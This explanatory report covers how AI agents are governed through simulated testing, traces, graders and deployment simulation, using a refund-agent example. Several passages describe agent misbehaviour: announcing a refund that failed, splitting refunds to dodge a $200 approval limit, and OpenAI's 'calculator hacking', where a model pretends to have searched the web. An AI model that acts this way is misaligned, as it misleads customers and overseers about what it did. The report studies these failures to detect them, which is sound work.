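# Simulation before release, reasoning traces and iterative improvement in the governance of AI agents

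## Agents, their records and the cycle of testing and revision

An AI agent is a language model placed in software that lets it call tools and take many steps towards a goal. A tool is any function that the software can run at the model's request, such as querying a database, making a payment or sending an email. Companies and public bodies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle requests from their own staff. They govern these agents by testing their behaviour in simulation before release, recording their actions and written reasoning while they run, and revising them when the tests or records reveal a fault.

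The word "agent" has no agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) distinguish agents by whether a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the system is running. This test is the easiest to apply because an engineer can check it by reading the software, whereas "limited oversight" is a matter of degree. A program that always looks up an order and then has a model phrase the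 reply is not an agent by this test, however little anyone supervises it.

The harness is the software around the model. It holds the instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and runs the loop that connects them. The harness sends the model its instructions and the history of the task so far, and the model returns text, which may include a request for a tool. If it does, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. The model therefore never accesses a database or a bank account directly, and the harness is the natural place to record or block a step.

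*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats the harness and model as a single object of testing. A shop that rewrites one paragraph of its agent's instructions therefore has a new agent to test, even if the model is the same. The guide also uses the term "evaluation harness" for separate software that runs tests and adds up scores. The developer trains the model and the deployer puts an agent built on it to work, though one organisation can do both.

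### A refund agent and one of its runs

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. The shop forbids refunds more than 30 days after delivery and requires a member of staff to handle any refund above $200. The retail part of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a public test of customer-service agents, has a similar setup, with a database of orders, a set of tools and a written policy.

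A trajectory is the full sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results in one run of an agent. In the run below, a logged-in customer has bought a kettle that leaks.

| Entry | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message | The customer reports that the kettle from order 5317 leaks and asks for her money back. |
| 2 | Reasoning | The refund rules depend on the delivery date and the price, so the order record comes first. |
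| 3 | Tool call | Order look-up for number 5317. |
| 4 | Result | One kettle, $64, delivered 12 days ago, paid by card. |
| 5 | Reasoning | Twelve days is within the limit of 30, and $64 is below $200, so the agent may issue the refund itself. |
| 6 | Tool call | Refund of $64 on order 5317 to the original card. |
| 7 | Result | Refund created, with a reference number. |
| 8 | Message | The customer learns that $64 is on its way back to her card. |
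| After the run | Final state | The refunds database holds one new record of $64 against order 5317. |

IMDA separates two properties that determine how much such an agent can do: its action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy, the degree to which it can choose its own steps. The refund agent's action-space is small but includes payments. It can act autonomously only up to $200, and IMDA describes this arrangement as one in which the agent operates and a human approves the critical steps.

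The shop can program the $200 limit into the refund tool, which then returns an error for any larger sum, or it can state the limit in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to comply. Yao and colleagues use both methods. Their tools reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, while other rules exist only in the written policy. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an instruction makes a violation less likely but cannot prevent one.

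### Why an agent is harder to check

An agent can take actions, as an ordinary program can, but its behavior varies, as a chatbot's does. An ordinary refund program issues refunds by following branches that its programmers wrote, and an engineer can test each branch. A chatbot writes each answer anew, but it returns only text and leaves any action to the reader.

Given the same complaint about the same kettle, the refund agent may look up the order at once on Monday, ask two questions first on Tuesday, and on Wednesday issue the refund before checking the date. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour at design time because there is no single behaviour to verify. One good run is therefore weak evidence, and IMDA advises testers to run the same cases many times, with small changes in wording, and to look especially for rare behaviour that would do serious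 damage.

Errors also carry forward because each step uses the results of earlier ones. If the customer has two orders and the agent looks up the wrong one, it can carry out every later step correctly and still refund the wrong purchase. IBM notes in an explainer on agent testing that a fault early in a long task may surface only much later. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of going right, the chance that all 20 go right is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. Real steps are not independent, since one wrong order number can spoil several steps at once, though a later look-up may also expose it.

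The third difficulty is that an agent's mistakes can have direct effects that are hard to undo. A chatbot that misstates the refund rules misleads a customer, while an agent that misapplies them pays out money. IMDA asks organisations to consider whether an action can be undone, and contrasts a wrongly scheduled meeting, which is easy to move, with an email to an outside party. The shop may be able to recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot unsend the email that announced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that autonomy gives people less opportunity to step in before a failure causes harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill-switches and rollbacks may not work for agents, and that some actions may be irreversible.

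An agent can also commit a violation through a sequence of steps that are each permitted. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and then sends an external email, where either step alone may be harmless. In the shop, a customer asks for $260 back and the agent issues two refunds of $130. A check on each payment passes both, and the staff member who should have approved the refund never sees it. Only someone who looks at the whole trajectory, or a tool that adds up earlier refunds on the same order, can catch this.

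### The answer and the state it leaves

Suppose the refund tool times out at entry 7, but the agent tells the customer that her money is on its way. A reviewer who saw only the messages would approve the conversation because it reads well, even though the refunds database is empty. Anthropic's guide makes the same distinction in its example of a travel agent. The agent's last message announces a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

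A grader is a rule, person or model that labels a trajectory as acceptable or not. Yao and colleagues use a rule. After each run, a program compares the final database with the one a correct run would produce and checks that the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the test partly because comparing databases removes subjective judgement from the result.

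However, an agent can break a policy and still reach the correct final state. The retail policy in τ-bench requires the agent to list the details of a return and obtain the customer's explicit "yes" before acting. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could skip this step and pass, because the database ends up the same either way. In the shop, an agent that never checks the delivery date will still leave the right state whenever the order is recent.

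Practitioners disagree about how closely a grader should check the steps an agent takes. Anthropic found that tests requiring a fixed order of tool calls are too brittle, because agents often find valid routes that the designers did not foresee, and it generally prefers to grade the result. IMDA wants testers to examine the whole workflow, including whether the agent called the right tools in the right order. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a grader needs to enforce the order of steps only when the order is itself a rule, as with consent before payment. In those cases, the grader should check the steps rather than the final state.

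Anthropic's sketch of a grader for a refund task combines the approaches. One check looks for a processed refund in the database, another requires that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund within a limit, and a model scores whether the agent explained the resolution clearly.

### What the record holds

A trace is the stored record, complete or partial, of a trajectory, which is what happened during an agent's run. Many engineers use the two words interchangeably. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, describe agent logs as semi-structured records that monitoring code generates while the agent runs. They can include the inputs and results of each operation, times and costs, the permissions in force, and any reasoning the system exposes.

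A trace's usefulness can depend on what it omits. If the shop stores messages and tool calls but discards tool results, someone investigating the missing refund can see that the agent called the refund tool but not that the tool timed out. The investigator then cannot tell whether the fault lies in the payment system, the tool or the database. If the trace includes the result, the investigator can see that the agent received no confirmation and announced the refund anyway. Wang and colleagues caution that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

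The reasoning trace, which researchers also call the chain of thought, is the part of a trace that contains the text a model writes before it answers or acts. In entry 5 of the kettle case, the model gives the date and the price as reasons for the refund. These reasons would not appear in any tool call. Such text is useful for finding faults, although it may not reflect what produced the action.

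### The cycle

Testing and recording yield different evidence, and each can partly fill a gap in the other. Tests run before any customer is at risk, but they cover only the situations someone thought to construct. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem an evaluation gap: performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Records from production, meaning operation with real users, show what customers ask and how the agent responds, but only after the fact. Organisations therefore combine testing and recording in a cycle.

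| Step | Question | Who acts on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate | Does the agent keep the rules when its actions have no real effect? | The deployer decides on a trial release; the developer or an outside evaluator may test the model separately. |
| Release to a few users | Does the behaviour hold with real customers, while errors are still affordable? | The deployer widens, holds or stops the release. |
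| Record | What did the agent do, and what state did it leave? | The deployer's staff intervene; a regulator may require the record. |
| Diagnose | Did the model, the instructions, a tool or the test itself cause the failure? | The deployer repairs the harness and reports faults in the model to the developer. |
| Revise | Which change removes the cause without undue cost? | The deployer changes instructions, tools or permissions; the developer may retrain the model. |
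| Test again | Has the fault gone, and does everything else still work? | The deployer approves the change; an outside evaluator may repeat the tests. |

The timeout example shows how the steps connect. Before release, the shop tests the agent with a language model that plays the customer and a stand-in for the refund tool. It uses these substitutes because, as IBM observes, an agent that emails customers cannot send its test emails to real ones. The stand-in tool always succeeds, so the agent passes. The shop then opens the agent to one customer in fifty, and within a week a customer complains about a refund that never came.

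The trace records the timeout, and engineers find two causes of the failure. The tool returned an empty reply instead of an error, and the agent's instructions did not cover failed payments. The shop repairs the tool and instructs the agent to announce a refund only once it has a reference number. It also adds a simulated timeout to its tests as a regression test, a stored case that engineers rerun after every change to check that what worked before still works.

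IMDA likewise recommends rolling agents out gradually, monitoring them continuously and using findings from production to update the tests. A deployer can limit who uses the agent, which tools it has or which systems it can reach. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, applied all three limits to its coding assistants. It began with its own employees, allowed only built-in capabilities and excluded critical infrastructure. IMDA also recommends that organisations match the scrutiny of a change to its risk, with a light review for a small edit to the instructions and a full review for a new model.

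### What governing an agent means

Someone governs an agent when they have the authority to permit, restrict, correct or withdraw it, and the evidence on which to base those decisions. The shop's manager permits refunds up to $200, restricts the agent to advice while engineers investigate a fault, corrects its instructions, and withdraws it if wrong payments continue. A regulator or an outside evaluator needs the same kind of evidence, though the law determines what each may demand.

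Kaptein and colleagues instead define the term as the right balance between a high rate of completed tasks and the legal, reputational and other costs of running agents. That is a sensible goal, but it depends on the organisation being able to estimate those costs, and they list risk calibration as an open problem. A third conception, in *Regulating AI Agents*, centres on people who can watch an agent in real time and override it. This is the most direct form of control but the hardest to sustain, because agents may work faster than anyone can follow and constant supervision removes much of the reason for using them.

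In practice, organisations have limited human attention for overseeing agents, so they vary the oversight by task. IMDA reports that Dayos, a business-software company, scored each type of internal IT request on how severe an error could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles password resets alone, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The agent also diagnoses failed connections between systems, but needs an engineer's approval before it acts. It is not used for security changes, though Dayos intends to reconsider this restriction as safeguards improve.

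IMDA advises organisations to plan for terminating an agent and for a fallback in case it malfunctions catastrophically. It also warns that staff may lose basic operational knowledge as agents take over their work. For example, if nobody at a shop can still process a refund by hand, switching off its agent also stops refunds.

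## Testing an agent against simulated users and tools

A scenario test places an agent in an invented situation with a known correct outcome. The agent talks to a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer, and works with stand-ins for its real tools. When the conversation ends, a grader compares what the agent did with what it should have done. The shop can use such a test to see how its refund agent treats a difficult customer without risking any money.

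### One refund test from start to finish

The tester first writes down the situation. In this example, a customer wants a refund for a toaster and a lamp, but only the toaster is within the shop's 30-day limit.

| Part of the test | Content | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The customer wants refunds for a broken toaster and a broken lamp, paid to her original card. | Simulated user |
| Hidden facts | She believes that both arrived in the same week. She gives the order numbers if the agent asks, objects once to a refusal and then accepts it. | Simulated user |
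| Starting database | Order 6120: toaster, $48, delivered 9 days ago. Order 6044: lamp, $90, delivered 41 days ago. No refunds on either. | Agent, through its tools |
| Policy | No refunds more than 30 days after delivery; staff handle refunds above $200. | Agent |
| Expected final state | One new refund of $48 on order 6120, to the original card, and no change to order 6044. | Grader |
| Expected conduct | The agent reads both delivery dates before it decides, and explains why the lamp does not qualify. | Grader |

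The simulated user opens with the complaint. The agent asks for the order numbers and looks up both orders, and the test software returns the records. The agent then refunds the toaster and explains that the lamp arrived too long ago for a refund. The simulated user objects that both parcels came in the same week, so the agent has to choose between the customer's account and the delivery record. If it keeps to the record, the simulated user accepts the refusal and sends a stop signal that ends the run.

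The grader finds one new refund of $48 and no other change, so the final state is correct. An agent that gave in would have issued a second refund of $90 and failed. The conduct check is meant to catch an agent that refunded the toaster before looking up its delivery date.

Each participant in the simulation should see only what its real counterpart would see. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues hide the customer's instructions from the agent and the agent's tool calls from the simulated user. If the model playing the customer could read a lamp's delivery date in those tool calls, it might never raise the objection that makes the test useful.

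The instructions must also lead to a single correct outcome. Without the words "paid to her original card", the simulated user might ask for the card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the grader would fail an agent that did as the customer asked. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction, ran a trial, read the trajectory and revised the wording until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks that agents rarely or never completed. Later researchers still found more to correct, and *SEATauBench*, a 2026 adaptation of these tests to Southeast Asian languages, uses revised versions of both the retail and the airline tasks.

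### Coded tools and invented results

A tester can supply the tools by writing a sandbox, a small program with its own database. In τ-bench each tool is a Python function, so the same call on the same data always gives the same result, and the grader can check whether the final database exactly matches the expected one. But sandboxes take work to build, and they simplify the real system. Yao and colleagues started from the simplest databases they could design, and a coded tool fails only in the ways its programmer foresaw. For example, the shop's first refund tool never timed out in testing because nobody had programmed a timeout.

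The alternative is to have a language model invent the results of tool calls. This approach goes back to ToolEmu, a 2023 system that Yao and colleagues describe as using language models to imitate tools and expose the safety risks of agents that misuse them. A tester can describe a payment system in a paragraph instead of building one. However, the model then has to work out every consequence of each call, including those its reply does not mention.

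*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately models simulate tools, using 400 tool calls from 167 small coded environments. For each call, seven models were given the complete data from before the call, the call itself and the tool's code, and were asked for the tool's reply and every change to the data. The correct answers came from running the code.

The models predicted the resulting data correctly at least 97% of the time when a call should have changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when a call did change the data. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% for calls that made a single change, and no model exceeded 4% for calls that made five. Several models did better at seven changes, which Liu and colleagues attribute to calls that repeat one simple change many times.

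For a single refund, the payment system may add a refund record, mark the order as refunded, update the customer's history and write a log entry. If the model simulating this system fails to mark the order, the agent may look it up again, find no sign of a refund and issue a second one. The grader would then count the simulated tool's error against the agent.

The tool's reply often doesn't show that a prediction has failed. For four of the seven models, the reply was exactly right in between 50% and 64% of the failed predictions with three or more changes. Models also invented rules. In one case the real program accepted three wildlife sightings, but DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates entered within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected the same sightings for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid.

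These scores partly reflect a strict test. Liu and colleagues required an exact match, including clock times that no model could know without running the code. Such values appeared in 23% to 28% of failed calls with three or more changes. Even if a grader accepted all of those failures, GPT-5.4 would get at most about 42% of these calls right. The main results also come from models running without extended reasoning, and newer models may do better. However, the models received the full current data before each call, which a tool simulator in a long conversation may have to reconstruct from the history.

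The shop should therefore write code to simulate any tool whose effects the grader will check, such as the refund tool. A model is better suited to simulating tools that only return information, such as a web search, and developers can give it recorded results from real runs so that it invents less. Even then, an implausible result may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

### τ-bench and its successors

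τ-bench contains 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline tasks have more complicated rules, with baggage allowances and cancellation rights that depend on the cabin and the customer's membership. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail runs and 35% of airline runs.

Only the agent can use tools in those tests, but customers often have to do something themselves. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the simulated user tools as well. In its telecom tasks, a customer may have no mobile data because her phone is in airplane mode. The agent can change her account settings, but only she can change the settings on her phone, so the agent has to find the fault and talk her through fixing it.

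A program assembles these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, the tool calls that repair it and a check that the service works again. The program can produce 2,285 combinations, of which the test uses 114. It also confirms that each problem persists until someone has applied every repair. Testers don't have to write the correct outcome by hand, but this method only works where a program can check the result.

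Barres and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 49% of runs on the telecom tasks, o4-mini in 42% and GPT-4.1 in 34%. Success rose by about 20 percentage points when the agent controlled the customer's phone directly, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in guiding the customer.

The simulated phone also makes the simulated user more reliable, because the model playing the customer can check the phone's status instead of making it up. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user had an error rate of 16% in the telecom tasks, compared with 40% in the retail tasks. The rates of critical errors were 6% and 12%. If an agent fails one retail run in ten, the simulated customer may therefore have caused many of those failures.

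All these success rates come from models that developers have since replaced, so they show what was difficult for agents in 2024 and 2025, not how well a current agent would do. The corrections to the retail and airline tasks also make old and new scores hard to compare. Researchers have also extended the tests. τ³-bench adds banking and spoken conversations. τ-trait has 218 tasks in retail, airline, telecom and telehealth, and varies the personality of the simulated user. *CAST* (2026) uses τ-trait alongside the original.

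### The chance of succeeding every time

A shop that handles thousands of refund requests needs an agent that treats the same request correctly each time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read as "pass hat k") to measure this consistency. It is the chance that all k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. That suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep the one that works, but a shop can't issue several refunds for one request and then choose the correct one.

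If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task, its pass^8 is 0.9 to the power of 8, or 43%. Pass^8 also depends on how the success rate varies between tasks. If the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is the average of 100% and 0.8 to the power of 8, or 58%.

| How success varies between tasks | Average success per run | pass^8 |
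|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 43% |
| Half always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 58% |
| Nine in ten always succeed, one in ten always fails | 90% | 90% |

The agent in the bottom row may be the easiest to manage, because the shop can identify the requests that always fail and send them to staff. The agent in the top row can fail on any request. GPT-4o's 2024 results fell between these extremes. Its 61% success rate in retail would have given a pass^8 of 2% if all tasks had been equally hard. The measured figure was about 25%, so it must have completed some tasks far more reliably than others.

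Testers do not know the true chance of success, so they run each task n times and count the c runs that succeed. They estimate pass^k for the task as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If nine of ten runs succeed and k is 8, there are 45 possible groups of eight runs, and nine of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 9/45, or 20%.

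This estimate is correct on average, though it seems low for an agent that succeeded nine times out of ten. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will complete all ten runs about 35% of the time, which gives an estimate of 100%. Across all possible results, the estimates average 43%, the true value. If testers simply raised the observed success rate to the power of 8, they would get 55% on average and overestimate the agent's reliability.

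The method needs at least k runs of every task, so a high k is expensive. *SEATauBench* uses k = 3 and divides the result by the ordinary success rate, which separates consistency from ability. Repeating each task an affordable number of times will not reliably reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

### Building a grader and checking it against people

Comparing databases shows whether the agent refunded the lamp, but not whether it explained its refusal clearly or hinted that a second complaint might succeed. Testers often use a language model to judge such questions, so they need to know how often its labels are right.

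*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta builds graders for agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. Meta first defines the possible outcomes, using seven labels that separate failures of the agent from cases in which the business never supplied the necessary information. Each conversation receives one label. If the shop's agent misapplies the 30-day rule, it needs better instructions or a better model, but if it never received the rule, the shop has to supply it.

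Separate model graders then answer narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent invented a fact or followed the required procedure. All graders use the same store of business facts, which prevents conflicting answers caused by one grader having an outdated price list. Fixed logical rules combine the answers into the final label. The company can change what counts as a failure by editing those rules, without rewriting the graders.

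To validate the result, a person labels a sample of conversations without seeing the grader's verdict, since seeing it might sway them to agree. If the two labels differ, another reviewer examines both, along with the grader's reasoning, and decides. The most reliable annotators audit some of these decisions. A disagreement may mean the grader was wrong, the person was wrong, or the guidelines were unclear.

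Simple agreement with human reviewers is a poor measure of a grader. Suppose 20 of 100 conversations contain a fault. A grader that approves everything agrees with a correct human reviewer on 80 of them but detects no faults. Luo and Gao instead use the net detection rate, which is the share of faulty conversations the grader flags minus the share of sound ones it flags. The grader that approves everything scores zero. One that flags 15 of the 20 faulty conversations and 8 of the 80 sound ones scores 0.75 minus 0.10, or 0.65.

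The score also indicates how much of a real improvement will appear in the grader's results. If the shop halves its fault rate from 20% to 10%, the second grader will report a fall from 23% to 16.5%, which is 6.5 points, or 0.65 of the true change. This holds only while the grader's error rates stay the same, so the shop has to repeat the check after changing the agent, the policy or the grader.

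Meta's experience shows why the check is necessary. By the time of the first audit, Meta had used its graders for more than a year, and each component looked acceptable. The audit measured a net detection rate of −0.022 for failures of the agent's ability, which is no better than chance. Later audits measured 0.22, 0.33 and 0.550. However, Meta revised its guidelines, graders and reviewer training during the same period, so it is impossible to tell from these figures which change helped.

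People working alone correctly judged whether one agent had completed its task only 67.9% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the grader alone and 82.1% for the two together. Luo and Gao report no confidence intervals, and the figures come from a single company, so they support using people and graders together but don't give a precise estimate of the benefit.

### How simulated users differ from people

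A reliable grader can still give a misleading result if the simulated customer behaves unlike a real one. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers first ran each τ-bench retail task five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and simulated user. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from zero to five out of five.

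Each participant played the customer in four of these tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. The researchers recruited about 40 people for most groups. In the United States, they compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. In the other countries, all participants were aged 18 to 34.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants as a whole, compared with 50% with simulated users. The difference is modest because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

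Seshadri and colleagues summarise such gaps as a calibration error. They take the absolute difference between the success rates with people and with simulated users at each level of difficulty, then average these differences, weighting each level by its number of human conversations. The error for Americans was 15.1 percentage points.

| Group | Age | Success with people | Calibration error, in points |
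|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The agent's success rate did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries, but it did between speakers of two American dialects, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap reached almost 19 percentage points among people aged 55 and over, although one of the two groups at that age had only 22 members. A shop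 that tested only with simulated users would not see that its agent served some customers much worse than others.

Part of the measured calibration error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task that an agent completes 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the "never succeeds" group would have looked easier on a second attempt with the same simulated user. The choice of tasks does not explain the difference between dialect groups, because everyone drew from the same 18 tasks.

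Simulated users also included words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions roughly twice as often. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. Human customers more often caused the failure through a misunderstanding or an incomplete request. However, they were acting out written instructions, so some of their mistakes may have come from misreading the task.

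The choice of user model also affects an agent's success rate. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If the shop tested two agents with different user models, it could mistake the effect of the user models for a difference between the agents.

Changing the simulated user's instructions only partly corrected the errors. Asking it to be less polite reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but increased it for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving it a typical name and home city improved the match for India but worsened it for Kenya. Seshadri and colleagues studied one agent in one kind of task, so the errors may be larger or smaller with other agents, but testers have no reason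 to assume that they disappear.

### Validating the simulated user first

Researchers have built evaluation suites, sets of measures that score how well a simulated user imitates real users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested these suites using real sessions in which people worked with agents on products such as websites and games. The researchers replayed each session with a normal simulated user and with a deliberately faulty one. A sound suite should give the faulty one a lower score.

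The ten faults included changing the user's goal, dropping requirements, stopping too early and approving broken work. Zhou and colleagues counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a suite fell reliably. Of three existing suites, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six faults, and VISTA detected five. The suites' combined scores were better for simulated users that approved broken work than for normal ones.

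All three failed to detect favouritism, in which the simulated user excused one agent's errors, accepted its imperfect work and gave it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranking. Each conversation could still look natural, because a real customer might plausibly be that lenient. The fault is visible only when someone compares how the same user treats different agents.

Favouritism by the simulated user does the most damage when that user's satisfaction is the score. In the refund test, the database would still show whether the agent had refunded the lamp. But the simulated customer could drop her objection with one agent and press it with another, which would give the first agent an easier test.

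A normal simulated user can also fail to tell good work from bad. In one pair of replays, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. The simulated user called both results "perfect", although one agent produced both image files and the other supplied only written prompts for making them elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues propose a suite that checks whether simulated users produce the same ranking of agents as real users, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each replay matches the original person's goals and requirements. The suite detected all ten faults, but this result needs some caution because the same team designed both the faults and the suite. The margin on favouritism was also small, with the suite's measure of ranking agreement falling by 0.04 and SimulatorArena's by a statistically uncertain 0.03. The suite was weak at sorting individual conversations.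 When the threshold let through 5% of the faulty replays, its best measure kept only 10% of the normal ones.

Luo and Gao propose validating the simulated user before using it to judge any agent. The simulated user has to express every goal in its instructions and add none, stay in character, and write messages that make sense. Repeated runs with an unchanged agent should also give roughly the same results. If the agent asks something the instructions don't answer, the simulated user should say that it does not know, because an invented order number could make a correct agent fail the test.

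For the refund test, the shop could first run the same agent many times and check that the simulated customer always asks about both items and objects once. It could then switch the user model to see whether the score changes, and add a simulated customer who accepts any answer to test whether its checks detect the fault. It could also ask a varied group of people to play the same customer. Even if a simulated user passes such checks, Luo and Gao do not treat it as equivalent to a real one, partly because ambiguous or deliberately incomplete messages are hard to imitate.

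## Replaying past conversations with a new model

A developer whose model is already in use can test a new model on people's past conversations with the current one, instead of inventing users. It removes the current model's last reply from each conversation and has the unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the new replies can be used to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release.

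Real users wrote the messages in these conversations, so the messages don't have the excess politeness that Seshadri and colleagues found in simulated customers. The messages are also fixed, so nobody reacts to what the new model writes.

### From an old conversation to a checked forecast

The method has five steps. First, the developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations and keeps only the part of each conversation up to and including the sampled message. This opening may be a single question or a long exchange.

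In the second step, the new model writes the next reply, in software that resembles production as closely as possible. Suppose a customer in one of the shop's stored conversations objected that her toaster and lamp arrived in the same week. The replay leaves out the old agent's answer, and the new model has to decide whether to refund the lamp.

The third step is an automated audit, which searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. In the fourth step, the developer adds any new kinds to its list, prepares a grader for each kind and freezes the graders. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour, and those deciding on the release can consider it.

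In the fifth step, after release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts. It checks whether its list missed anything important, whether each kind of misbehaviour became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were.

The graders must stay frozen because changing a grader could make the model appear to have changed. The forecast can succeed even if the graders are inaccurate. A grader that misses half of all cases before release will probably miss about half afterwards too, so the two rates will still match. A good match therefore shows that the developer can predict its graders' labels, but the developer needs separate evidence that those labels are right.

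### What OpenAI tested

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all from the versions that reason before answering. Each simulation needs conversations from an earlier model, so the four releases yield three sets of forecasts. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes and reconstructed the other two sets afterwards.

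The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and all traffic from the company's coding agent, so the main results describe ordinary chat.

GPT-5 labelled only the last reply in each conversation, looking for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern unsafe content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's result or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

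Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first uses Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing set of test prompts taken from past conversations in which its models had misbehaved. This set covers nine of the content categories. The second forecast is available for every category and assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one.

### Forecasting the direction of change

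The simulation did best at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. In the nine categories covered by both the simulation and the older prompts, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the three releases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the older prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84% of such cases.

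Part of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the older prompts' six misses. In those three cases, the older prompts drew no unsafe replies from either the old model or the new one, so they gave no direction of change. Without these cases, the simulation leads by 9 to 7 out of 10. If smaller changes count as well, it leads by 20 to 16 out of 27. Both comparisons rest on few cases. The extremism results also show a real weakness in the older prompts, because prompts that draw no unsafe replies from either model cannot detect a change between them.

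Williams and colleagues replayed conversations with both the old model and the new one and compared the two simulated rates. An error that affects both simulations equally cancels out in this comparison, which makes the direction of a change easier to forecast than a rate. For harassment, the simulation correctly predicted an increase but badly underestimated its size. The simulated rate rose from 27.5 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 38.6 with GPT-5.1, while the observed rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4.

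### Calculator hacking

The audit in the third step has had one success, involving a habit that first appeared in GPT-5.1 and that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

When the researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, they found the habit, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. OpenAI notes that replay can expose a failure absent from the original conversations, because the new model writes the reply. A list of tests based on old failures would probably have missed this one.

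However, calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. It was also the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so they had no other known case on which to test the audit.

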